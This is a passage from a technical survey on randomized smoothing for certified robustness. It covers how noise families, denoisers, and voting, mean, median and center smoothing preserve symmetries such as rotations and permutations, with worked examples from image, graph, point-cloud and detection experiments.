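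Isotropic Gaussian noise around x has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so its density at z depends only on the distance between z and x. An isometry g preserves distances and volumes, so the noise around g•x has the same density at g•z as the noise around x has at z. Isotropic Gaussian noise is therefore equivariant under all Euclidean isometries, including rotations, reflections, translations and permutations. If noise has independent coordinates and its distribution is unchanged by every rotation, it must be Gaussian.

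Molecules require less symmetry from the noise, because the group applies the same rotation to every atom's position and doesn't mix the coordinates of different atoms. Moving each atom independently to a uniformly random point in a small ball around it would be enough, but the certificate would then need a different bound.

Noise can also consist of random transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) smooths image classifiers by randomly changing an image's brightness, contrast or gamma (an exponent applied to the pixel values), or by randomly blurring or shifting it. It then certifies predictions against the same type of change. On 500 ImageNet images, 69% of the predictions were correct and provably stable under brightness shifts of up to 0.4. For shifts of the image by up to 56 pixels in each direction, the figure was 49%.

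Schuchardt and colleagues show that noise consisting of random transformations is equivariant if each transformation commutes with the group. Changing brightness, contrast or gamma treats all pixels alike, so it commutes with 90-degree rotations and with every other permutation of the pixels. Blurring with a round filter commutes with 90-degree rotations if it treats all borders of the image alike.

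Shifts fail this test, because moving an image to the right and then rotating it a quarter turn counterclockwise gives the same picture as rotating it first and then moving it up. Random shifts can still form an equivariant noise family, because only the distribution has to match. Korzh and colleagues draw the horizontal and vertical shifts independently from the same normal distribution, so a quarter turn leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Shifting images only horizontally would break the symmetry, as in the example with noise on one coordinate.

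For graphs, the noise flips bits. The Cora-ML experiment described earlier used sparsity-aware noise, which deletes and inserts edges with different probabilities and can treat yes-or-no node attributes the same way. The probabilities differ because most graphs have few edges. Inserting edges with the deletion probability of 0.8 would have turned a few thousand citations into almost three million.

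Sparsity-aware noise flips each bit independently, with a probability that depends only on the bit's current value. Renumbering the nodes permutes the bits, so the noise is equivariant under graph isomorphisms. A rule that never deletes the edges of nodes 1 to 10 would break this symmetry because the node numbers are arbitrary.

### Input-dependent noise levels

Using the same σ for every input is a compromise. An image the model recognizes even under heavy noise would get a larger certified radius from a larger σ, while an image close to a decision boundary needs a small one. Several methods therefore let σ depend on the input x. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show that such methods often lacked a valid certificate, because the usual bound assumes the same σ at the original and perturbed inputs.

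This matters a great deal in high dimensions. A small color image from the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers. With σ = 0.5, almost all noisy copies lie about 27.7 from the image, give or take 0.35. If σ is 5% smaller, the distance is about 26.3. The two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap, so a worst-case model could classify them quite differently. Súkeník and colleagues calculate that if the winning class has probability 0.999 at a CIFAR-10 image, the image's certificate cannot cover any input whose σ is less than 95.3% of the image's σ. For ImageNet-sized images, the limit is 99.4%.

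*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a separate smoothed classifier to select σ from a short list. This classifier's certificate gives a radius within which σ stays constant, so the main classifier's ordinary certificate applies there without comparing different noise levels. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. On CIFAR-10, this increased certified accuracy by 15.6% to 20.0% relative to earlier input-dependent methods at radii between 0.5 and 1. Predictions took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

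To see what symmetry requires, let g be an isometry. The noise around g•x is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ(g•x). Transforming the noisy copies of x by g also gives a Gaussian centered at g•x, but with standard deviation σ(x). The noise family is therefore equivariant exactly when

σ(g•x) = σ(x).

The certificate for σ doesn't ensure that an image x and its rotated copy get the same σ, because it only covers inputs near x, and the rotated copy is usually far away. A method could select σ = 0.25 for a microscope image and σ = 1 for the same image turned on its side, each with a valid certificate. The main classifier might then give the two images different labels even if its base model is rotation-invariant.

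Proposition 3 also provides a remedy. The selector of Sun and colleagues is itself a classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise and a vote, so the selected σ is invariant if the selector's base network is. Other designs are harder to fix. Some earlier designs store a region around each test input and reuse its σ for later inputs in that region. The prediction then depends on earlier inputs, and the rotated image may fall into a region with a different σ. If σ depends on the distance to the nearest training image, it is invariant only if the training set contains all transformed copies of its images or the distance is the one induced by the group action.

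### Asymmetric noise

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu et al., 2025) adds different amounts of noise to different pixels, because some matter more for the prediction than others. The noise has the general form Σε + m, where ε is isotropic noise, Σ is an invertible matrix and m is a fixed offset. If ε alone would give a radius of R for the same vote shares, the certificate covers every shift δ with ‖Σ⁻¹δ‖ ≤ R. For Gaussian noise, this region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions with the most noise. On three image datasets, the method improved certified accuracy at large radii by up to 182.6%.

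Suppose ε is Gaussian and g multiplies inputs by a matrix A. The noise is then equivariant if

AΣΣᵀAᵀ = ΣΣᵀ and Am = m.

The first condition is that A preserves the noise covariance, or equivalently that it maps the certified ellipsoid onto itself. This still allows useful asymmetry. For example, one could give hydrogen atoms more noise than carbon atoms, with equal noise in all directions for each atom. Rotating the molecule leaves the covariance unchanged, and reordering the atoms moves each noise level along with its atom.

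For images, Hong and colleagues use independent noise with a separate standard deviation for each pixel, so Σ amounts to a map of noise levels. They obtain this map in three ways.

A fixed pattern adds little noise at the center of the image, where the object usually is, and more toward the edges. At position (a, b) relative to the center, the noise level is κ‖(a, b)‖² + ι for constants κ and ι, where the norm can be |a| + |b|, the Euclidean length or the larger of |a| and |b|. A quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a), which leaves all three norms unchanged, so these patterns preserve equivariance under quarter turns. They don't preserve it under shifts, because an object that moves from the center to the edge receives more noise.

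A small network can also learn one map of noise levels for the whole dataset. The training objective doesn't require this map to be symmetric, but averaging it over the four quarter turns makes it so. The averaged noise levels remain positive, so the certificate stays valid, although they may no longer be the best for accuracy.

Finally, a network can compute a new map for every input. The noise levels s and the offset m must then turn with the image:

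s(g•x) = g•s(x) and m(g•x) = g•m(x).

A map of noise levels has to be equivariant, rather than invariant like a single noise level for the whole image. Hong and colleagues compute m from x and then s from x + m. If both networks are equivariant, x + m and s rotate with x. But they use ordinary convolutional networks, which generally don't commute with quarter turns because their filters have an orientation.

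The maps for individual inputs have a more serious problem. The certificate uses noise computed from the clean input x and keeps it fixed when x changes to x + δ. In use, the predictor receives only x + δ and computes the noise from that. The certificate therefore applies to a predictor whose noise is fixed at x, not to the smoothed predictor f. Making the maps equivariant doesn't help, because Proposition 2 can only extend a certificate that holds for f. The fixed patterns and the maps for whole datasets don't have this problem.

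### Noise confined to a feasible set

Some noisy copies are impossible as inputs, and the model is too unsure about others for their votes to be useful. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies predictors that discard noisy copies outside a set K and take the vote among the rest. The remaining copies follow a Gaussian centered at x and conditioned on K.

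Let g be an isometry. Transforming the noisy copies of x by g gives a Gaussian centered at g•x and conditioned on g•K. Adding noise directly around g•x gives the same Gaussian conditioned on K. These distributions agree exactly when g•K = K, up to differences of zero volume. Every element of the group must therefore map K onto itself, though it may move individual points within K.

If K is the set of all images with color values between 0 and 1, permuting the pixels leaves K unchanged. A filter that keeps a noisy copy when the classifier's highest class probability exceeds 0.9 is invariant if these probabilities are. Khilji and colleagues also test a filter that keeps z if |u·z + b| lies between two positive bounds, where the direction u and the number b are learned from training images. A quarter turn g replaces u with g•u, so the filter is invariant only if g•u = u, or if g•u = −u and b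 = 0. A learned direction will hardly ever satisfy either condition.

However, symmetry doesn't make the certificate valid. Suppose the filter keeps 10% of the noisy copies and the base model assigns 90% of those to the same class. The Gaussian bound applies to the probability that a copy is both kept and assigned to this class, which is only 0.09. Substituting 0.9 into the usual formula is wrong in general, because the share of copies kept changes with the input.

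Khilji and colleagues give an example on the number line with σ = 1. The filter keeps z if |z| > 1, and the label is the sign of z. At x = −0.1, the negative label receives 57.6% of the surviving votes, which would give a certified radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at zero, which is 0.1 away. Reflecting the line leaves the kept set K unchanged and swaps the labels, so the smoothed predictor is equivariant even though the certificate is false.

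The same error appeared in a released classifier with a confidence filter. Khilji and colleagues found 12 images, out of 128 selected, whose labels changed within the radius that the formula gave. The usual formula is valid if K is convex. For any other fixed K, one can count the discarded copies in the total and use the probability that a copy survives with each label. In the example, this gives the correct radius of 0.1.

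One can move a noisy copy that falls outside K to the nearest point of K instead of discarding it. If K is closed and convex, this point is unique. If the isometry g also maps K onto itself, the nearest point to g•z is g applied to the nearest point to z, so the correction is equivariant. The correction needs no new certificate, because any step applied after the noise can count as part of the base model.

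### A denoiser before the model

Instead of training the base model on noisy images, many recent methods first remove the noise. If D is the denoiser and c is the original model, the base model becomes h(z) = c(D(z)). The Gaussian certificate remains valid because it holds for any base model. If D and c are equivariant, so is h, since

c(D(g•z)) = c(g•D(z)) = g•c(D(z)).

An invariant classifier doesn't by itself make the smoothed model invariant. If the denoiser reconstructs an upright image and its rotated copy differently, the classifier receives two images that are not rotated copies of each other.

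The denoiser is often a diffusion model, a network for generating images that learns to estimate the noise in a noisy image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe the version that removes all the noise in one step. It selects the training stage whose noise level matches σ, scales the noisy image accordingly, and subtracts the estimated noise. In the original scale,

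D(z) = z − σn(z),

where n(z) is the network's estimate of the noise in units of σ. If g acts linearly, D is equivariant exactly when the noise estimate is, so that n(g•z) = g•n(z).

The estimate n(z) of the noise is never perfect, so if the true noise is σε, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − n(z)), which may not look like the images the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues find that the denoised image's distance from the clean image grows with σ, and they retrain the classifier on noise chosen to mislead it. Retraining doesn't affect the invariance of a classifier whose architecture makes it invariant for all weights, but a classifier that only learned its invariance from rotated training images could lose it unless the retraining also includes rotated images.

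In theory, a denoiser can be equivariant without being designed to be. The ideal denoiser, which has the smallest mean squared error, returns the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy image z, weighted by their probability given z. *A New Convergence Analysis of Plug-and-Play Proximal Gradient Descent Under Prior Mismatch* (2026), a paper on image restoration, proves that this denoiser is equivariant if the distribution of clean images is invariant. Adding isotropic Gaussian noise preserves the invariance, so the density p of noisy images is also invariant. The ideal denoiser is z + σ²∇log p(z), where σ² is the noise variance. If the group consists of rotations and reflections, transforming z transforms the gradient in the same way, so the denoiser's output transforms that way too.

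Trained denoisers only approximate this ideal. Renaud, Guez and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Denoisers for Plug and Play Image Restoration*, point out that most network architectures aren't designed to represent invariant image distributions. A common remedy, which *Equivariant plug-and-play image reconstruction* (2023) also uses, is to average the denoiser over the group:

D̄(z) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹•D(g•z),

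where the sum runs over all |G| elements of the group. The average is equivariant by construction. For quarter turns it requires four runs of the denoiser per noisy copy, or 400,000 runs for a certificate based on 100,000 copies, and for large groups it is impractical.

*Equivariant plug-and-play image reconstruction* reduces the cost by drawing a random group element at each step of the restoration instead of averaging over all of them. The same idea works for smoothing: draw a uniformly random g for each noisy copy z and use g⁻¹•D(g•z). If k•z replaces z, the result is

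g⁻¹•D(gk•z) = k•((gk)⁻¹•D(gk•z)).

Since gk is also uniformly random, the denoised image has the earlier distribution transformed by k. The proof of Proposition 3 uses only this equality of distributions, so one run per noisy copy is enough to preserve the symmetry exactly.

Whether the denoiser should be equivariant depends on the images. Unlike microscope images, most landscape photographs have a natural top, where the sky is, and the ideal denoiser can use this. Forcing a denoiser to ignore orientation would make its reconstructions worse on average, which could lower the vote shares and shrink the certified radii.

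## Voting, averaging and taking medians component by component

The most common smoothing schemes treat each component of the output separately. A component may be the label of one pixel, the label of one node in a graph or one coordinate of a force vector. They combine the values each component takes across noisy copies of the input by a vote, a mean or a median.

Schuchardt and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that every scheme of this kind is equivariant under permutations of the components. Suppose g moves component j of each output to position k. Component k of the transformed output then has the same distribution as component j of the original. The scheme applies the same rule to every component and uses only that component's distribution, so it returns at position k what it returned at position j before the transformation, which means the new prediction is the old one transformed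 by g. The argument also works for a finite set of sampled outputs.

The permutation case covers quarter turns of pixel labelings, reorderings of a point cloud and renumberings of a graph. It also covers invariance, because leaving every component in place is a permutation. The three schemes differ in which other kinds of equivariance they preserve and in what one can certify.

### Majority vote

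The vote returns the most frequent class at each component. The certificate given earlier requires this class to have a probability p above 1/2. If every other class has probability at most q, one can do better. The Gaussian bound keeps the winner above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and the others below Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ), so the winner stays ahead for every ε below

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With p = 0.45 and q = 0.2 this is 0.36σ, although no class has a majority.

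A vote also commutes with any renaming of the classes, since the most frequent label remains the most frequent under its new name. This matters for medical images, to which *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies randomized smoothing. Suppose a model labels each pixel of a chest X-ray as background, left lung or right lung. If we mirror the image and read it as a picture of a mirrored patient, the labels must move with their pixels, and "left" and "right" must trade places. If someone flipped the file by mistake, the anatomy is unchanged and the labels should only move with their pixels. The vote commutes with both actions, so which one is right depends only on the task and the base model.

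Taking the median of numeric labels would not be equivariant to swapping left and right. Let background be 0, left lung 1 and right lung 2, and suppose that at some pixel each label appears in a third of the noisy copies. The median is 1. After the swap the labels are still equally frequent, so the median is still 1, but it should be 2.

Voting separately at each component can also produce an output that is invalid as a whole. Suppose exactly two of three entries must be on, and the base model returns (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with equal probability. Each entry is on in two thirds of the outputs, so the vote returns (1, 1, 1), which breaks the rule and which the base model never returns. The symmetry and the certificate still hold. Each entry keeps its majority within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(2/3) ≈ 0.43σ, so the vote is certified to return the same invalid output throughout that radius.

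The vote can return (1, 1, 1) even when the three outputs are not equally likely. If their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then (1, 1, 0) is the most common output, but the entries equal 1 with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so the vote is still (1, 1, 1). Averaging also fails, because the mean of the three equally likely outputs is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), whose entries add up to 2 as required but are neither 0 nor 1.

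### Certified segmentation

A segmentation model can be certified by voting at every pixel and reporting the smallest certified radius, but a single unstable pixel can then make the radius for the whole image too small to be useful. SegCertify, a method by Fischer and colleagues, avoids this by leaving a pixel blank unless its most frequent class has a probability above a threshold τ of at least 1/2. All remaining pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). For σ = 0.25, this is 0.17 if τ = 0.75 and 0.41 if τ = 0.95.

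Fischer and colleagues state that the thresholded labeling stays the same at these pixels, but this is slightly too strong. At the edge of the certified ball, the Gaussian bound only guarantees the class a probability above 1/2, which may be less than τ, so the pixel could turn blank. It cannot receive a different class, and a plain vote would still give it the same label.

The larger difficulty is statistical. An image from the Cityscapes dataset of traffic scenes has 1024 × 2048 pixels, or about 2.1 million. If each pixel's test has a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying an unstable pixel, a single image could contain about 2,100 false certificates. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests, so keeping the chance of any false certificate in the image below 0.1% requires testing each pixel at a significance level of about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

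If a class had a probability of only τ, it would win all n runs with probability τⁿ, so even a pixel that gets the same class in every run passes only if τⁿ is below the required level. This takes 75 runs for τ = 0.75 and 419 for τ = 0.95. Fischer and colleagues used 100 and 500. By the same calculation, 300 runs allow τ up to about 0.93. Consistent with this, certified accuracy in their experiment with 300 runs declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed.

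Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and leaves fewer pixels blank. It sorts the pixels by strength of evidence, tests the strongest at the Bonferroni level, and relaxes the level slightly after each success until a pixel fails. Whether a pixel passes depends on the others, so the method is no longer strictly componentwise. It remains equivariant under permutations because it ignores where each pixel lies. Both corrections are valid under any dependence between errors at different pixels, which is essential here because all pixels share the same noisy images.

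On 100 Cityscapes images, an ordinary network labeled 97% of the pixels correctly, and a network trained on noisy images labeled 91% correctly. SegCertify labeled 88% correctly with a certified radius of 0.17 and left 11% unlabeled. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 without retraining doubled the radius but reduced the share of correctly labeled pixels to 34%. When the images were first shrunk to half their height and width, which averages out some of the noise, that share rose to 86% at the larger radius.

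Point clouds were harder. When the task was to assign each point of a 3D object to a part, such as a chair's legs, accuracy fell from 81% to 62%, and 32% of the points were left unlabeled. Fischer and colleagues explain that noise may move a point onto a different part of the object.

Smoothing is also slow. Certifying one full-size Cityscapes image took 93 seconds, compared with half a second for a single run of the model. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, report that a later smoothing method needed 153,600 runs and 1,204 seconds per image. They instead build networks whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. These networks need only one run to certify an image, which they measured to be about 600 times as fast as smoothing with comparable guarantees. Their approach requires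 a network designed and trained for this purpose, whereas SegCertify works with any model.

Other successors keep SegCertify but change its inputs. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a coarser class where the finer ones fluctuate. A pixel that the model labels "car" on half the copies and "truck" on most of the others can still count as "vehicle". The method is equivariant to a renaming of the classes only if the renaming preserves the hierarchy. Swapping left and right lung does so if both belong to the coarser class "lung".

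*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* combines SegCertify with noise along the directions in which similar images differ. On face images with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 84%, compared with 27% for ordinary Gaussian noise. The guarantees differ, because the new certificate covers only changes along at most 500 directions in image space. The experiments also used a network that had not been trained on noise, which hurts ordinary smoothing most.

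*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies SegCertify to attribution maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. Tiny changes to an image can greatly change its map without changing the decision. Earlier certificates gave a single bound on the similarity of two whole maps. Anani and colleagues instead mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant, which turns the map into a segmentation with two classes. Of the twelve attribution methods they compared on five image classifiers, LRP and RISE best balanced stability, correct localization and faithfulness to the classifier. LRP traces the output back through the network layer by layer, while RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

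This is a practical case of the two-of-three problem. Every noisy copy has exactly K% of its pixels marked important, but the smoothed map may have more or fewer. The pixels' probabilities of being important add up to K% of the number of pixels, so the share of pixels that exceed the threshold τ can be anything from zero to just under K/τ percent. For K = 50 and τ = 0.75, up to two thirds of the pixels could be certified as belonging to the top half. Each certificate is correct for its own pixel, but the smoothed map as a whole is not a ranking.

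### Votes on point clouds and citation networks

In the experiment with 40 kinds of object mentioned earlier, Schuchardt and colleagues used the ModelNet40 dataset and smoothed two networks with Gaussian noise and a vote. Both networks ignore the order of the points. PointNet processes each point separately and keeps the largest value of each feature over all points, while DGCNN also connects every point to its 20 nearest neighbors. Neither is invariant under rotations, so the certificates don't extend to rotated clouds.

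With σ = 0.05, the smoothed PointNet classified 88% of the test objects correctly and the smoothed DGCNN 90.4%. With σ = 0.25, these figures fell to 75.5% and 79.9%. DGCNN's certified accuracy at this noise level was up to 6.3 percentage points higher than PointNet's.

The largest certified distance was about 0.8, for clouds scaled to fit into a ball of radius 1. If all 1,024 points move equally far, each can move by 0.8/√1024 = 0.025. This limit comes from the sampling, not the networks. Even if all 10,000 runs agree, we can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that the class has a probability of at least 0.9993, which gives a certified distance of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9993) ≈ 0.8.

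3DVerifier, a certification program designed for PointNet, certifies an average distance of 0.959. These certificates also extend to reordered clouds. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 would need about 110,000 unanimous runs to certify that distance for a single object. 3DVerifier is therefore clearly stronger where it applies, but it cannot handle DGCNN, while smoothing works the same way on both networks.

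For the citation network Cora-ML, the base model was a two-layer graph convolutional network, which mixes each paper's features with those of its neighbors. A vote over a million noisy graphs assigned each paper one of seven topics. Schuchardt and colleagues set the confidence level at 99%. If this applies to each paper separately, up to about 24 of the 2,428 test papers could have false certificates, the problem that SegCertify's corrections address.

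The experiment's main finding is that the certificates are much more sensitive to the cost of inserting edges than to the cost of deleting them, but the noise itself produces such a difference because it is far more likely to delete an existing edge than to insert a missing one. Suppose a paper receives a wrong topic on 1% of the noisy graphs. If an attacker inserts an edge, that edge survives the noise with probability 0.2, whereas without the attack it would appear with probability 0.001. A worst-case model could give the wrong topic whenever the edge is present, which raises the error to about 21%. If the attacker deletes an edge, no outcome becomes more than 1.25 times as likely, so the error is at most 1.25%. Repeating the calculation for several edges gives a certificate for 3 insertions or 17 deletions, whatever the network is.

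The smoothing experiment alone therefore cannot show that the network is more vulnerable to insertions. Better evidence comes from a noise-free certificate that Schuchardt and colleagues computed for a related type of network. Raising the cost of insertions from 1 to 4 almost tripled certified accuracy in some cases, while the same change for deletions added at most 2.9 percentage points. Insertions had also been more effective in earlier attacks on graph networks.

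### The mean

When outputs are numbers, one can return their expected value. The mean commutes with every affine map, meaning any map that multiplies the output by a matrix A and adds a vector b, because

E[Ay + b] = A E[y] + b.

These maps include rotations, reflections, translations, stretches, shears and permutations. The mean also preserves linear relations between components. If the forces on a molecule's atoms add up to zero for every noisy copy, their means do too.

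The certificate requires a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the output. If the mean at x is m, let q = (m − l)/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1. Chiang and colleagues give the following limits for the mean at any input within distance ε of x:

l + (u − l)Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ) and l + (u − l)Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ).

This is the Gaussian bound in another form. If we rescale the outputs to lie between 0 and 1, we can treat each one as the probability that a random model answers "yes". The model's overall probability of answering "yes" is q, so the Gaussian bound applies to q.

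Averaging gives no certificate without limits on the base model's output. Suppose the model returns one million in a region that a noisy copy of x hits once in a million times, and 0 everywhere else. The mean is 1. After a shift of σ toward the region, a noisy copy can hit it about 87 times as often, which raises the mean to 87. If the region has a probability of 10⁻¹² and the output there is 10¹², the mean at x is still 1, but the same shift can raise it to about 800. Rarer regions with larger outputs can make the jump arbitrarily large while the mean at x stays at 1.

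Even when a coordinate has limits, the bound on its mean is often weak. If a coordinate lies between 0 and 1,000 and its mean is 500, the bound guarantees only that the mean stays between 309 and 691 after an input shift of σ/2. The range is this wide even if every noisy copy gives exactly 500, because the bound uses only the mean and not how tightly the outputs cluster. For a mean of 950, the range is 874 to 984. Chiang and colleagues point out that boxes in the middle of an image therefore get weaker guarantees than boxes near its edges.

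One has to impose the limits in a way that preserves the symmetry. Cutting off each coordinate at ±2 turns the vector (3, 0) into (2, 0), which has length 2. If we first rotate the vector by 45°, the result is (2, 2), which has length 2.83. Shortening every vector that is longer than some B to length B does commute with rotations. The certificate can use this limit directly. Consider the component of the output in the direction in which the mean moves. It lies between −B and B, and no event changes its probability by more than 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, so the mean moves by at most

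2B(2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1).

For ε = σ/2 this is 0.39B.

Translations are harder to handle because an output that shifts with the input is unbounded, since Gaussian noise can move the input arbitrarily far. One solution is to predict an offset from the center of the input points instead of a position. Translations don't change the offset, so its length can be bounded. The mean of the noisy center is the true center, and how it moves with the input is known exactly.

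### The elementwise median

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses the mean for outputs with known bounds and recommends the median for outputs without them. A component's median over the noisy copies needs no bounds because a few extreme outputs hardly affect it.

The median's certificate, from Chiang and colleagues, follows from the Gaussian bound. Let u be the value at the percentile Φ(ε/σ) of the output distribution at x. At any input less than ε from x, the output is at most u with a probability above Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ) = 1/2, so the median there is at most u. The same argument from below shows that the median is at least the value at the percentile Φ(−ε/σ). For ε = σ/2, the median at the new input lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the output distribution at x. If all noisy copies of x give 500, the median stays at 500. If the outputs at x follow a standard normal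 distribution, the median moves by at most ε/σ, whereas the bound for the mean is infinite.

For an output with several coordinates, one takes the median of each. The certified intervals together form a rectangular region, and ε₂ is the distance from the prediction to the region's farthest corner.

The elementwise median commutes with maps that multiply each coordinate by its own factor and add a constant. A positive factor preserves the order of the values, so the median stays the median. This also holds for a negative factor, which reverses the order, as long as the median is unique. If every value in an interval is a median, reversing the order swaps the ends of the interval, so Schuchardt and colleagues define the median as the midpoint. The elementwise median also commutes with permutations of the coordinates, and therefore with quarter turns, which send (a, b) to (−b, a).

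Other rotations mix the coordinates, so the elementwise median is not equivariant to them. Suppose the output is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Both coordinates have median 0, so the prediction is (0, 0). A 45° rotation sends the three outputs to (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose elementwise median is (0, 0.71). An equivariant scheme would have returned (0, 0). Rotating the new prediction back gives (0.5, 0.5), halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the outputs were forces on a molecule, the prediction would depend on how the coordinate axes were oriented.

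*COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine several sensors. It takes elementwise medians of three-dimensional boxes whose parameters include an angle between 0 and 2π. This angle raises a further problem because it wraps around.

The median can also break relations between components. Suppose the forces on three atoms in a line are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) or (−1, −1, 2) with equal probability. The forces always add up to zero, and so does their mean, (0, 0, 0), but their elementwise median is (−1, −1, −1), which would push the whole molecule to one side.

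### Median smoothing for object detection

An object detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order vary, but the median requires a fixed set of coordinates. Chiang and colleagues therefore convert each list into a table with numbered slots. For each noisy copy of the image, they remove most of the noise, run the detector, sort the boxes, and fill unused slots with ∞. Each slot holds four coordinates and a class label, and they take the median of each entry over the copies.

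The check combines the lower and upper limits of a box's four coordinates in all 16 possible ways. The box is certified if the worst combination overlaps enough with the true box and the lower and upper limits for the label are the same.

Chiang and colleagues note that a median is always a value the model produced. This is true of each coordinate, but the box formed from those medians may be one the model never produced. For example, suppose a box is given by the coordinates of two opposite corners, and a slot contains (0, 20, 10, 30), (20, 0, 30, 10) or (40, 40, 50, 50) with equal probability. The coordinate-wise median is (20, 20, 30, 30), which overlaps none of the three boxes.

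Sorting is meant to make the result independent of the order in which the detector lists the boxes. Whether sorting preserves the symmetries of the image depends on the sorting rule. Chiang and colleagues tried sorting by objectness, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. If the detector is equivariant under quarter turns, these scores don't change when the image turns, so every box stays in its slot. The same is true for shifts and reflections.

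They also tried sorting by the position of the box's center, which must give priority to one direction. Suppose vertical position comes first, and three cars of equal size stand side by side with their centers at the horizontal positions 20, 50 and 80. Noise slightly changes their vertical positions, so that each order is equally likely. Every slot in the sorted list then contains 20, 50 and 80 equally often, so its median is 50. The smoothed detector returns the middle car three times and loses the other two. If we turn the image by 90°, the cars are stacked, their order is stable, and the detector finds all three. If horizontal position comes first, the detector loses two of the stacked cars instead.

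To reduce such mixing, Chiang and colleagues divide the image into a 3 × 3 grid and sort the boxes in each cell separately. This would solve the problem for the three cars if they were in different cells. Turning or reflecting a square image maps the grid onto itself, but shifting the image does not. A car whose center lies on a grid line falls into one cell in about half of the noisy copies and into the neighboring cell in the rest. It may then have no majority in either cell and be missing from the output, although a slight shift of the image would restore it. Separate tables for each object class avoid this problem because moving the image does not change the classes.

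Filling empty slots with ∞ breaks equivariance to reflections under every sorting rule. Suppose a box is missing from two of five equally likely copies, and its left edge lies at 10, 12 and 20 in the others. The median of 10, 12, 20, ∞ and ∞ is 20. If the picture is 100 wide, this edge lies at 90, 88 and 80 in the mirror image, and the median with two infinite values is 90. Reflecting this back gives 10 instead of 20. Quarter turns also reverse one coordinate, so they have the same problem. One remedy is to compute the median twice, with ∞ and then with −∞ for missing boxes, and return the midpoint. This gives 15 for the original and 85 for the mirror image, which are reflections of each other. Both medians have the usual certificate, and both are finite if the box appears in more than half of the copies.

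Chiang and colleagues use 2,000 noisy copies and always take the same one of the two middle values, which causes a smaller asymmetry. Taking the midpoint would also fix this. The median of the class labels depends on how the classes are numbered, as in the lung example. If person is 1, bicycle 2 and car 3, a box labeled person on 40% of the copies, bicycle on 20% and car on 40% gets the label bicycle. Voting on the label would avoid this.

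The experiments used the detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 photographs, with σ = 0.25 and changes of up to 0.36. Average precision, which is high when a detector finds many objects with few false alarms, was 48.7% for the original detector. The best smoothed version, which sorted by position within grid cells and classes, had an average precision of 32.0% and a certified average precision of only 4.2%. Sorting by objectness instead, which preserves more symmetries, gave only slightly lower figures of 30.3% and 4.0%.

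The certified figure is low partly because the limits, with these settings, are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. A slot that is empty on more than 7.5% of the noisy copies has an infinite upper limit, so its box cannot be certified. The bound may also be loose, since an attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%. However, that attack estimated its direction from five noisy samples per step, and a stronger attack might do more damage.

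*LipSSD* (2026), which makes detectors more robust by limiting how fast their outputs can change, credits median smoothing with certifying boxes and classes directly but describes it as hard to use where detection has to be fast. Chiang and colleagues' version runs the detector 2,000 times per image instead of once.

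## Center smoothing

The elementwise median depends on the choice of coordinate axes, so when a molecule is rotated, the median of its predicted forces may not rotate with it. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing uses only the distances between whole outputs.

Center smoothing requires a distance d on the outputs. A ball of radius r around an output y consists of all outputs within distance r of y. The method finds the smallest ball that holds at least half of the output distribution and returns its center. Suppose the base model returns the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) with equal probability, and d is Euclidean distance. A ball must contain at least two of the points to hold half of the distribution. The closest two are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the smallest ball has radius 0.5 and the prediction is its center, (0.5, 0).

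### Two overlapping balls

Let R be large enough that the ball of radius R around f(x) holds more than half of the output distribution at every input x′ within distance ε of x. By the Gaussian bound, it is enough if this ball has a probability above Φ(ε/σ) at x itself. For ε = σ/2, this means 69% of the outputs, and for ε = σ it means 84%. Kumar and Goldstein prove that in this case

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ 2R.

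1. At x′, the ball of radius R around f(x) holds more than half of the output distribution.
2. By definition, f(x′) is the center of a ball that holds at least half of the same distribution. Let r′ be its radius.
3. The two probabilities add up to more than 1, so the balls overlap. Let y be a point in both.
4. By the triangle inequality, d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ d(f(x), y) + d(y, f(x′)) ≤ R + r′.
5. No ball with a radius below r′ holds half of the distribution at x′. By step 1, a radius of R is enough, so r′ ≤ R.

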